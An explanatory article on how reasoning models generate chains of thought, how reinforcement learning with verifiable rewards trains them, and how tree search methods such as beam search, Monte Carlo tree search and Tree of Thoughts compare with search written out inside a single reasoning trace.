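# How reasoning models search, what checks them, and how far they extrapolate

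## How a reasoning model writes and learns its chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A single instance of this working is called a reasoning trace. Developers usually start with a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, and most of the leading AI systems now work this way.

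Reasoning traces look much like search. A trace may pursue one approach, drop it, return to an earlier point and try another, much as a chess program follows a line of moves and then takes it back. But a chess program can use the rules of the game to check whether a line ends in checkmate, while a model working alone on a proof has only its own judgement of whether the proof holds. How much that difference matters depends on how the model generates a trace and what its training rewards. Public evidence on both comes mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, and often from small ones, because the leading laboratories publish only summaries of their models' reasoning.

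### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "7 × 2 =", it might assign 97% to "14" and divide the rest among the other tokens. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

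Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a recursion. If x is the prompt, f is the function that takes a sequence to its next token, and the dot joins two strings, then

f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

so that fᵏ(x) is the prompt followed by the first k generated tokens. The recursion leaves out the random draw, a common simplification in theoretical work.

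The same loop generates the chain of thought and the final answer, and it only appends tokens. To "go back" to an earlier point, the model writes new text that takes up that point again. The abandoned attempt stays in the sequence and can still influence later tokens. Because tokens are sampled at random, the same question can produce different traces with different answers. Training relies on this variation, as the arithmetic example below shows.

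### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. To produce one token, the model passes its internal representation of the sequence up through the stack once. At each layer, a position can take in information from earlier positions, but only from the layer below. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the number of steps is limited to about the number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper.

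Writing a token gets around this, because the new token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass and makes whatever it records available to all the layers again. In a standard transformer, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this point to measure the longest run of dependent elementary operations that a model can perform between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the paper's upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. A 27-fold increase in size therefore raises the upper bound roughly 2.6-fold, whereas a trace of a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes in sequence.

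*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 7 × 26 as an example. The chain breaks the product into 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. Each step is easy by itself, and each written result is an input to what follows. A current model can probably compute this product in one pass, but the decomposition starts to matter with ten-digit numbers.

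Theorists have turned the intuition into proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal ask what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens if it may write a given number of intermediate tokens first:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, those within reach of circuits of fixed depth and moderate size |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
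| Proportional to n | Among other things, the behaviour of any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, the first row excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. The second row adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help. The transformers in the lower rows are more powerful because they can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each token records the machine's state at one step, what it wrote and which way it moved along its tape. For the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then uses attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier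 positions, to retrieve what that place last held.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of constant depth can use T written steps to solve anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that more steps keep adding power. Once there are at least as many steps as the input length n, even a small increase, say from n to n^1.01, lets the transformer solve new problems. Much of the power in these theorems comes from feeding the model's output back in as input. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), even one artificial neuron, fed its own output for polynomially many steps, can compute everything in a class that contains all polynomial-time problems.

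These results describe what some setting of the weights could do. They do not show that training finds that setting, and they concern inputs that grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that one of the theorems on single-pass failure would apply to a real 7-billion-parameter model only for prompts longer than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a stack of layers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can simulate finite-state machines and decide graph connectivity. A few dozen layers may therefore do more on short inputs than the fixed-depth theorems suggest.

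He and colleagues tested this argument by training small transformers, mostly with four layers, on a task equivalent to tracking five objects through a sequence of shuffles and reporting their final arrangement. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved all lengths tested, from 8 to 128. Models trained to answer at once did well on short sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. The length at which this happened grew with the number of layers, which is hard to explain except by serial depth.

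The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is less clean, but the effect is large. In a single-author preprint, Kurtulush tested three open models that had no special training for long reasoning, first limiting their answers to a few dozen tokens and then allowing up to 2,048. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the longer limit raised Llama-3.1-8B from 13.8% to 73.6% and Qwen-2.5-32B from 39.9% to 93.8%. On two multiple-choice tests that depend more on recall, no model gained more than 4.6 points. The serial account predicts this pattern. However, Kurtulush sorted the benchmarks by depth only roughly, and on a programming test the smallest model lost 28.7 points when it wrote out its steps. These comparisons also cannot show whether the text of a given trace drives the answer that follows it.

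Some newer designs relax the limit that a fixed stack of layers places on serial computation. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the network's internal state back in along with each token, so text is no longer the only route from the last layer back to the first. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which quotes his reply, also measured depth per token in open-weight models and found that it has grown only slowly in recent years. Developers have increased serial computation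 mainly by having models write more.

### From prompting to training

Writing out steps was known to help models before anyone trained them specifically to produce long chains of steps. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who built GSM8K, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on its problems. According to Kurtulush, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they had the model output only the final answer. The same year Nye and colleagues taught models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. Chain-of-thought prompting, which doesn't change the model's weights, followed in 2022. Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated their form. Kojima and colleagues then found that telling the model to think step by step, without examples, was often enough.

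With o1, released in September 2024, OpenAI trained the chain of thought itself. It reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question, but it kept the full traces private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and an account of its training. One variant, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first imitating worked solutions, and its traces grew longer during training. Much of what researchers have since learned about reasoning traces comes from R1 and from smaller models trained on its output.

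### One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. DeepSeek used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). To illustrate one step of GRPO with a single arithmetic problem, suppose the question is 7 × 26 and the answer key lists 182.

The training software first has the model answer the question eight times. Because each token is a random draw, the eight traces differ. Suppose two of them end in 182 and six end in something else. The check gives the two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the group's average is 0.25. Each trace then receives an advantage, its reward minus that average: +0.75 for the two correct traces and −0.25 for the six wrong ones. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43, which turns the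 figures into roughly +1.73 and −0.58.) Finally the software adjusts the weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log P(traceᵢ | question)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of trace i and ∇ log P is the change in the weights that would make the trace more probable. Traces that scored above the group's average become more likely and the rest less so. In practice the software also limits how far one update can move the model, and it repeats the procedure over many thousands of questions.

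The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a trace shares that trace's advantage. The check compares only the last line with the answer key. For example, a trace for 7 × 26 might run 7 × 20 = 130, 7 × 6 = 52, 130 + 52 = 182. Both multiplications are wrong, but the errors cancel and the whole trace earns full credit. If another trace correctly gets 140 and 42 but adds them to get 172, the update makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake. Over many problems, sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so training favours them on average, but this guarantees nothing about any particular step. Some developers reward intermediate steps directly, which requires a way of judging them.

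If all eight traces in a group succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With RLVR, the model therefore learns from problems it already solves some of the time.

The check normally ends with training, because someone who asks a finished model a hard question does not supply the answer. Its effect on the weights remains, for instance as a greater tendency to go over a sum twice. Going over the sum again is a self-check, since the model uses the same weights that produced the sum. There are exceptions, such as a programming assistant that can run a test suite, but they depend on something outside the model.

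### What repeated sampling can reach

Since one question can yield many different answers, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, p = 0.01. The chance that 256 samples all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.076, so pass@256 is about 92%. With groups of eight, as in the arithmetic example, pass@8 would be under 8%, so more than nine in ten groups on this problem would contain no correct trace to reinforce.

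Evaluators score a benchmark by averaging pass@k over its problems, but the average at a single k doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across those problems. One model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try. Both score 50% at k = 1, but at k = 8 the first still scores 50% and the second scores above 99%. Much of the dispute over whether RLVR gives a base model new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable depends on comparing models' pass@k at small and large k.

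To benefit from a high pass@k, someone must also be able to pick out the correct answer. When p = 0.01, a user who drew 256 samples would get, on average, two or three right answers and about 253 wrong ones, with no answer key to tell them apart.

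## What tree search is and what its guarantees depend on

A tree search builds attempts one step at a time, keeps the unfinished ones, and selects after each step which to extend. Repeated sampling instead starts every attempt from the beginning. Under certain conditions, a tree search is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists.

The 24 puzzle shows how this works. The player gets four numbers and must make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 4, 9, 10 and 13, for which one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

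### The parts of a search

A state is a situation that the search can reach. In the 24 puzzle, it is the set of numbers still to combine, which starts as 4, 9, 10, 13. A legal move replaces two of these numbers with the result of one operation on them, so 10 − 4 = 6 leads to the state 6, 9, 13. The goal test checks whether a state is a solution. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) defines the goal for this puzzle as having only one number left and that number being 24.

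Each pair of numbers allows six moves, because order matters in subtraction and division. Four numbers form six pairs, which gives 36 first moves. Each first move leaves 18 possible second moves, and each of those leaves 6 third moves, so there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play out the puzzle, less a few that would divide by zero. These form a tree, with the starting state at the top and a line for every move.

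To explore a state, the program generates the states one legal move away. The frontier is the set of states it has generated but not yet explored. Many programs also keep a record of visited states, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same state. In this puzzle, for example, 10 − 4 followed by 13 − 9 leaves 4 and 6, and so does the reverse order. Exploring a state again only wastes time here, because every move leaves one fewer number. But in a sliding-tile puzzle, where the player can undo any move, a search without a record may revisit the same states forever.

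Backtracking means leaving one line of moves and resuming from an earlier state. A value function estimates how promising an unfinished state is, while the goal test determines whether the current state meets the goal.

### Depth-first, breadth-first and beam search

Depth-first search always continues from the newest state. Suppose the program takes the pairs in numerical order and tries addition first, then the larger number minus the smaller. It starts with 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13, 13. It then tries 10 + 13 = 23 and 13 + 23 = 36. This fails the goal test, so the program backtracks one step and tries 23 − 13 = 10, which fails too. No route from 10, 13, 13 makes 24, and once the program has tried them all, it backtracks to the start. Every other way of combining 4 and 9 also fails, as does 4 + 10. The eighth first move it tries, 10 − 4 = 6, leads to 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24, after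 about a thousand states. The program needs little memory because it stores only the current line and the untried alternatives along it.

Breadth-first search explores every state at one depth before it goes deeper. Here it generates all 36 states after one move and all 648 after two before it produces any final number. It always finds a shortest solution, but every solution in this puzzle takes three moves, so the larger frontier has no benefit.

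Beam search also works level by level, but it keeps only the b states that the value function scores highest. With b = 2, it generates at most 36 + 2 × 18 + 2 × 6 = 84 states. It finds the solution if the value function scores 6, 9, 13 high enough to be kept at the first level and 4, 6 high enough at the second. But if the value function gives higher scores to states that contain a number close to 24, the beam keeps 4, 9, 23 (from 10 + 13) and 4, 10, 22 (from 9 + 13). Neither can make 24, so the search fails even though the puzzle has a solution.

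### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

No program can play out every line in chess, so older programs looked a limited number of moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with handcrafted rules, and passed the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that generations of game programmers made sure to try all moves, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, deliberately skips some moves, and it worked much better in Go.

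The program runs many simulations, each with four stages:

1. Select: starting at the top of the tree, follow the highest-scoring move at each state until reaching one that the program has not yet explored.
2. Expand: add the states one move beyond it to the tree.
3. Evaluate: estimate how good the position is. Early versions played random moves to the end of the game and took the result.
4. Back up: pass the estimate to every state along the path, updating each one's visit count and average value.

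AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network in this loop. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position. At the selection stage, the program scores a move by

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of earlier simulations through the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations through the current state, and n is the number of those that took this move. The constant c sets how much weight unexplored moves get. The second term shrinks as n grows, so a move needs good results to keep attracting visits.

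Suppose a program has run 16 simulations on the 24 puzzle with c = 1. The move 4 + 9 has P = 0.5, 12 visits and Q = 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 4/13, or about 0.25. The move 10 − 4 has P = 0.1, one visit and the same Q, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.30. The next simulation goes to 10 − 4, even though the network gave it a fifth of the probability it gave 4 + 9.

AlphaZero gets its ground truth from the rules of the game, which determine the legal moves and score a finished game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started the network from random weights and had it play against itself. After each game, training moved the network's value estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the search's choices. Most positions in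 a search are far from the end of a game, so AlphaZero relies on value estimates almost everywhere, but training has fitted those estimates to true results.

The trained program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and its play improved more than Stockfish's with extra thinking time.

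### The guarantee, premise by premise

The search will find a solution if one exists, provided that there are finitely many states, the program generates every legal move and no others, it never discards a state without exploring it unless it has already recorded the same state, and the goal test is correct. Any solution is a sequence of states that begins with the starting state, which is on the frontier from the beginning. Whenever the program explores one state in the sequence, it generates the next, which either joins the frontier or is already on record. Because there are finitely many states and the program discards only duplicates, it either stops earlier at another solution or reaches the last state in the sequence, which the goal test accepts.

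Under the same premises, if the frontier empties before the search finds a solution, none exists. This is how an exhaustive search proves that 1, 1, 1, 1 cannot make 24.

This argument doesn't depend on the value function, which affects the order in which the program explores states and therefore how long the search takes. A bad value function makes the search slow but not wrong, as long as the program doesn't use it to discard states.

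If the space is infinite, depth-first search can follow one endless path and never reach the branch that holds the solution. Breadth-first search eventually finds a solution if one exists and each state has finitely many moves, but it may run forever if there is no solution. This can happen in proof search, because one can always add another line to a proof. A finite space can also be too large to search completely. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) notes that the number of possible next steps in text grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

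A search program that miscalculates a move can arrive at a 24 that the original numbers do not make, and one that omits legal moves may miss every solution. Language models normally leave out some legal moves when they propose them. *Fleet of Agents* (2024) prints a prompt for the 24 puzzle whose worked example lists eight first moves for 2, 8, 8 and 14, though the rules allow 22 different ones. Language models also tend to propose different moves when asked twice about the same state, and Sharon points out that most proofs of completeness assume the same state always gets the same moves.

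The premise that no branch gets lost does not hold for beam search, as the example with a beam of width two showed. A program can safely discard a branch only if it can prove that the branch cannot change the result. Chess programs such as Stockfish use alpha-beta pruning, which, as Silver and colleagues explain, cuts a branch only if another line is provably at least as good.

An incorrect goal test can reject the solution when the search reaches it, or accept a wrong answer and stop. The second error becomes more likely as the search grows. For example, a test that wrongly passes 1% of failures would pass nearly 40 of the 3,888 ways to play out the 24 puzzle. An exact test is easy to write for this puzzle. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a standard algebra library to simplify the proposed expression and compare it with 24. The test must also confirm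 that the expression uses the right numbers, or "4 × 6" would pass.

### Search over steps written by a language model

Tree of Thoughts applied these methods to text. An ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model for parts of it. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with no extra training. For the 24 puzzle, the program gives GPT-4 the remaining numbers and asks for possible next steps. It then asks GPT-4 to rate whether each resulting state can reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and samples each rating three times. The program keeps the five best states and repeats. This is a beam search of width five, though the paper calls it breadth-first.

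On 100 of the harder puzzles from an online collection, this search solved 74%. A beam of width one solved 45%, and a single chain of thought solved 4%. About 60% of the single chains had failed after their first step, for instance by writing "4 + 9". GPT-4 came before reasoning models, so the 4% is weak evidence of what a current model can do in one chain, where no outside program keeps the frontier. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a later outside search, reports 81% on the same puzzle, again with the model estimating how promising each state is.

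GPT-4's judgement takes over several parts of the search at once:

| Component | AlphaZero in chess | Tree of Thoughts on the 24 puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Available moves | The rules give all of them | GPT-4 proposes some of them |
| Result of a move | The rules determine it | GPT-4 does the arithmetic |
| Value of an unfinished state | A network trained on the results of games | GPT-4 rates the chance of reaching 24 |
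| Which state to explore next | The search program decides | The search program decides, using GPT-4's ratings |
| Test of a finished attempt | The rules score the game | No exact test during the search |

The last row is surprising, given how easy the exact test is. The published procedure outputs the final state that GPT-4 rates highest, and the researchers check the arithmetic afterwards, when they score the answer.

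Yao and colleagues tested whether proposing steps or rating them mattered more by giving one role at a time to the weaker GPT-3.5. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, 31% when the roles were reversed, and 19% when GPT-3.5 did both. On this puzzle, good proposals mattered more than good ratings.

In a second task, crosswords with five rows and five columns, pruning by GPT-4's judgement lost some correct solutions, but exploring every branch did worse with only 100 steps available. The program searched depth-first and abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but obscure words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". With pruning, the method solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without pruning, the search found the correct solution to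 4 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search could not solve within the step limit, but it selected only one of these solutions as its best answer. The share of correct words also fell from 60% to 41.5%.

Later systems divide the work similarly. In the longer version of his paper, Sharon compares twelve implementations from nine papers. Any value function they use is a learned estimate, not one computed from an explicit model of the problem. Three of the mathematics systems test correctness by comparing the result with a reference answer that was unavailable during the search. Creative writing has no exact test, so the model judges both the drafts and the finished text. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that tree search helps most where a reliable check of the finished answer is available, such as unit tests for a program.

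### When a larger search does worse

A larger budget can hurt a search only if the search does not meet the premises of the guarantee. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, on the school word problems of GSM8K and on the 24 puzzle. Each move was a line of text. They first trained the model on worked solutions to each task, then trained a second copy as the value network, using sampled solutions that they had marked right or wrong by the final answer.

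The repaired version, ReSCALE, uses the same model and value network but chooses moves differently. The table gives average accuracy in percent over several settings at each budget. On GSM8K, the small budget was 500 to 2,000 tokens per problem and the large one was 16,000 to 18,000.

| Task and search method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
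| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| 24 puzzle, AlphaZero-style | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| 24 puzzle, ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

The decline is clear on GSM8K, but the evidence for it is weaker on the 24 puzzle, where the drop is only 1.4 points, not much more than the variation between settings.

In search trees that had led to wrong answers, the researchers found that the program had spent most of its visits on a few moves and barely examined the others. Larger budgets made the imbalance worse. Because the program favours the most visited move at the top of the tree, it passed over alternatives that might have been better.

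ReSCALE forces the program to spread its visits at the top of the tree. It uses Gumbel sampling to pick different candidate lines, adding random noise to the log of each line's probability. It then narrows the candidates by Sequential Halving. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, for example, each candidate gets one simulation, the better four get two more each, and the best two get four more each before the program picks a winner. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full method scored 60.1%. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points without the halving and by 1.7 without the noise.

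The repair left the value network unchanged, so much of the failure came from how the search allocated its visits. The network's errors probably contributed too, because concentrating visits on a few moves does harm only if those moves are wrong. AlphaZero's network learned from millions of games scored by the rules, whereas this one learned from a few dozen sampled solutions per training problem. Even after the repair, using roughly ten times as many tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 3.3 points.

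## How one chain of thought can carry out a search

Unlike Tree of Thoughts, a reasoning model working alone has no outside program to keep the tree, so any tree it searches has to be in the text it writes. For the 24 puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a short trace might read:

> 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13, 13. 13 + 13 = 26 and 26 − 10 = 16, no. 13 − 13 = 0 and 10 + 0 = 10, no. Wait, try another way. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9, 13. 6 + 9 = 15 and 13 + 15 = 28, no. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 6. 4 × 6 = 24, yes.

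This text encodes the following tree:

```
4, 9, 10, 13
├─ 4 + 9 = 13  → 10, 13, 13
│   ├─ 13 + 13 = 26 → 10, 26
│   │   └─ 26 − 10 = 16   no
│   └─ 13 − 13 = 0  → 0, 10
│       └─ 10 + 0 = 10    no
└─ 10 − 4 = 6  → 6, 9, 13
    ├─ 6 + 9 = 15   → 13, 15
    │   └─ 13 + 15 = 28   no
    └─ 13 − 9 = 4   → 4, 6
        └─ 4 × 6 = 24     yes
```

The search is depth-first but far from exhaustive. It covers 4 of the 3,888 ways to play out the puzzle, and it stops exploring the state 10, 26 after trying one of six possible final moves. Stopping there misses no solution, because 10, 13, 13 cannot make 24, but the trace does not show this.

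### What stands in for each part of a search

| Part of a tree search | Counterpart in a trace |
|---|---|
| State | A partial result in the text, such as "leaves 6, 9, 13" |
| Legal moves | Whatever steps the model writes, legal or not |
| Result of a move | The model's own calculation |
| Frontier | No list, only earlier states with untried steps that the text may never mention |
| Record of visited states | The earlier text itself |
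| Backtracking | A phrase such as "wait, try another way", then a step from an earlier state |
| Value function | Usually unwritten, sometimes a remark such as "this looks promising" |
| Goal test | The model's own comparison of its result with the goal |

A model can carry out some of these operations without writing them down. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written searches that spelled out the states, the order of exploration, the backtracking and the goal checks, but not the value estimates or the pruning. They argued that leaving an operation unwritten made the model more likely to develop its own version, which further training could then improve.

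The frontier and the record of visited states are the hardest parts of a search for a model to track. A search program keeps both as lists and looks them up directly, but a model has to reconstruct them from text that may be thousands of tokens back. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) shows that this reconstruction can fail even in a very simple task. Transformers trained to list the nodes of a given tree did so reliably in breadth-first order but failed in depth-first order. In the breadth-first traces, the latest entry in a written queue determined the next node. To go back up the tree in depth-first order, the model had to recognise that it had already visited every child of a node, and the mentions of those children were scattered through the trace.

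"Wait, try another way" also doesn't say where the new attempt starts. If the next step is "13 − 9 = 4", it leaves 4, 4, 10 when applied to the starting numbers, but 4, 6 when applied to 6, 9, 13. Both the reader and the model, when it writes the following step, have to determine which state the model returned to.

### Training on written searches

Ordinary text contains few searches to learn from. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that textbooks print finished proofs and omit the failed attempts behind them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point through a finite set. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced theory, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half,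 and the reason for that choice only becomes clear later. Xiang and colleagues describe how people arrive at such a solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the z's are exploratory thoughts, the s's are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. Standard training data contain q, the s's and a. The proposal, which they call Meta-CoT, is to train models to write the z's as well.

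Gandhi and colleagues had already tested this on a small scale with Countdown, a version of the 24 puzzle in which each problem has four numbers and its own target between 10 and 100. They used twelve simple search programs, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, to generate 500,000 written searches, of which about 57% reached the target. A transformer with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these searches, solved 51.27% of problems with new inputs. The same network trained on 500,000 solutions without dead ends solved 25.73%.

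The search-trained model did twice as well as the baseline, although it had seen fewer correct solutions. But it also wrote much more per problem and could make many attempts where the baseline made one. Gandhi and colleagues print an example search with the target 18 and the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search generates 30 intermediate states, then returns to the sixth, which contains 30 and 12, and subtracts to get 18. Each state in these traces has a numbered label, so a line such as "Moving to Node #0,0,0" identifies exactly where the search resumes.

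The model made about two arithmetic mistakes per trace and scored slightly below the average of the programs it had learned from. Further training on correct and efficient traces raised its score by about 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve, and Gandhi and colleagues thought this was a sign that the models might be discovering new strategies. Xiang and colleagues were more cautious, noting that reinforcement learning had only matched the performance of ordinary search programs and had not produced a new search algorithm.

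Xiang and colleagues' own attempt to move from puzzles to mathematics had little success. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sequences of up to seven wrong solutions followed by a right one, using MATH, a collection of competition problems. The trained model made more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 solutions for the easiest and 5.84 for the hardest, but the best run gained only 2% in accuracy over the original model. They attribute this to the small training set and to a mismatch between their method and the reinforcement learning the model had already undergone.

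Generating better searches for mathematics is expensive. One Monte Carlo tree search, run on a single problem, estimated the value of each partial solution by sampling 128 completions and comparing them with the known answer. The tree used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100.

Xiang and colleagues also compared traces from several reasoning models on that problem. The o1 trace jumped between lines of argument and kept returning to the same points, much like the synthetic search. DeepSeek-R1 did more explicit checking, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to restart from the beginning instead of from an intermediate step. The researchers suspect that developers had used written searches in training. But a single math problem is weak evidence for that, and R1-Zero developed long traces without being trained to imitate examples.

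### A token for backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a dedicated token for backtracking in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. They used 500,000 training examples for Countdown, half of them clean solutions. Each of the others began with a correct partial solution, followed by a wrong step and then the backtrack token. The training loss excluded the wrong step, so the model learned to recognise mistakes without learning to make them.

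When the model answers a question, an outside algorithm draws N continuations from it. The algorithm sets aside those that contain the backtrack token, returns some of them to the previous state and has the model continue from there, repeating this for up to b rounds. It then selects the candidate with the highest average probability per token under the model. The rollback deletes the bad step from the text, which an ordinary trace would keep.

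When Llama-3.2-1B was trained only on clean solutions, a single answer was right 28.6% of the time on targets that had occurred in training. Training with the backtrack examples barely changed this, at 28.9%. Sampling 32 continuations with no rollback (b = 0) raised accuracy to 70.7%, and one round of rollback raised it to 73.5%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from drawing many answers and setting aside those the model had marked as bad. Yang and colleagues suggest that the token substitutes for a separate reward model. The Countdown results are better evidence that the model learned to check its answers than that it searches within one chain.

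The results on mazes were different. After training on 100,000 mazes, the model solved 83.0% of 30-by-30 grids in a single answer, compared with 50.8% for a model trained only on optimal paths. Eight continuations raised the 83.0% to 91.8%, and adding a round of rollback raised it to 91.9%.

Yang and colleagues then trained the Countdown model for three rounds on its own correct solutions, which an automatic evaluator selected. After this training, the model reached 79.6% accuracy with a single answer averaging 34 tokens, too few to write out much of a search. A written search can thus provide training data, and the trained model may no longer need to write the search out.

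### Pointers to earlier states

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, tested directly whether it helps to record where each step resumes. They used three tasks: restacking blocks, crossing a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. For each task, they wrote out best-first searches, which always explore the state with the best estimated value, in two formats. One gave only each action and the resulting state. The other also numbered every state and named the one that each step extended. In a similar notation, the second half of the 24 trace would be:

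```
state 0: 4, 9, 10, 13
from 0:  10 − 4 = 6  → state 1: 6, 9, 13
from 1:  6 + 9 = 15  → state 2: 13, 15
from 1:  13 − 9 = 4  → state 3: 4, 6
```

They first trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, on about 20,000 written searches per task. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on another 20,000 problems, rewarding searches that were correct and short. The outside search in the table is a best-first search program that used the same model, also trained by reinforcement learning, to score possible moves. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of search steps.

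| Task | Trace without pointers | Trace with pointers | Outside search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3%, 8.3 | 100.0%, 7.3 | 99.8%, 8.6 |
| Grid | 94.9%, 14.8 | 100.0%, 14.3 | 100.0%, 17.0 |
| Sokoban | 85.9%, 63.5 | 89.6%, 52.8 | 99.1%, 64.1 |

In principle, a model that can read its whole trace has an advantage over a program that scores one move at a time, because it may be able to use a failure on one branch to assess another. Without pointers, the model did not have a higher success rate than the outside search on any of the tasks. With pointers, it matched or slightly beat the outside search on the two easier tasks. In Sokoban, the outside search used an exact simulator to compute the result of every move. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal moves as the model wrote its trace, its success rate rose from 89.6% to 98.9%.

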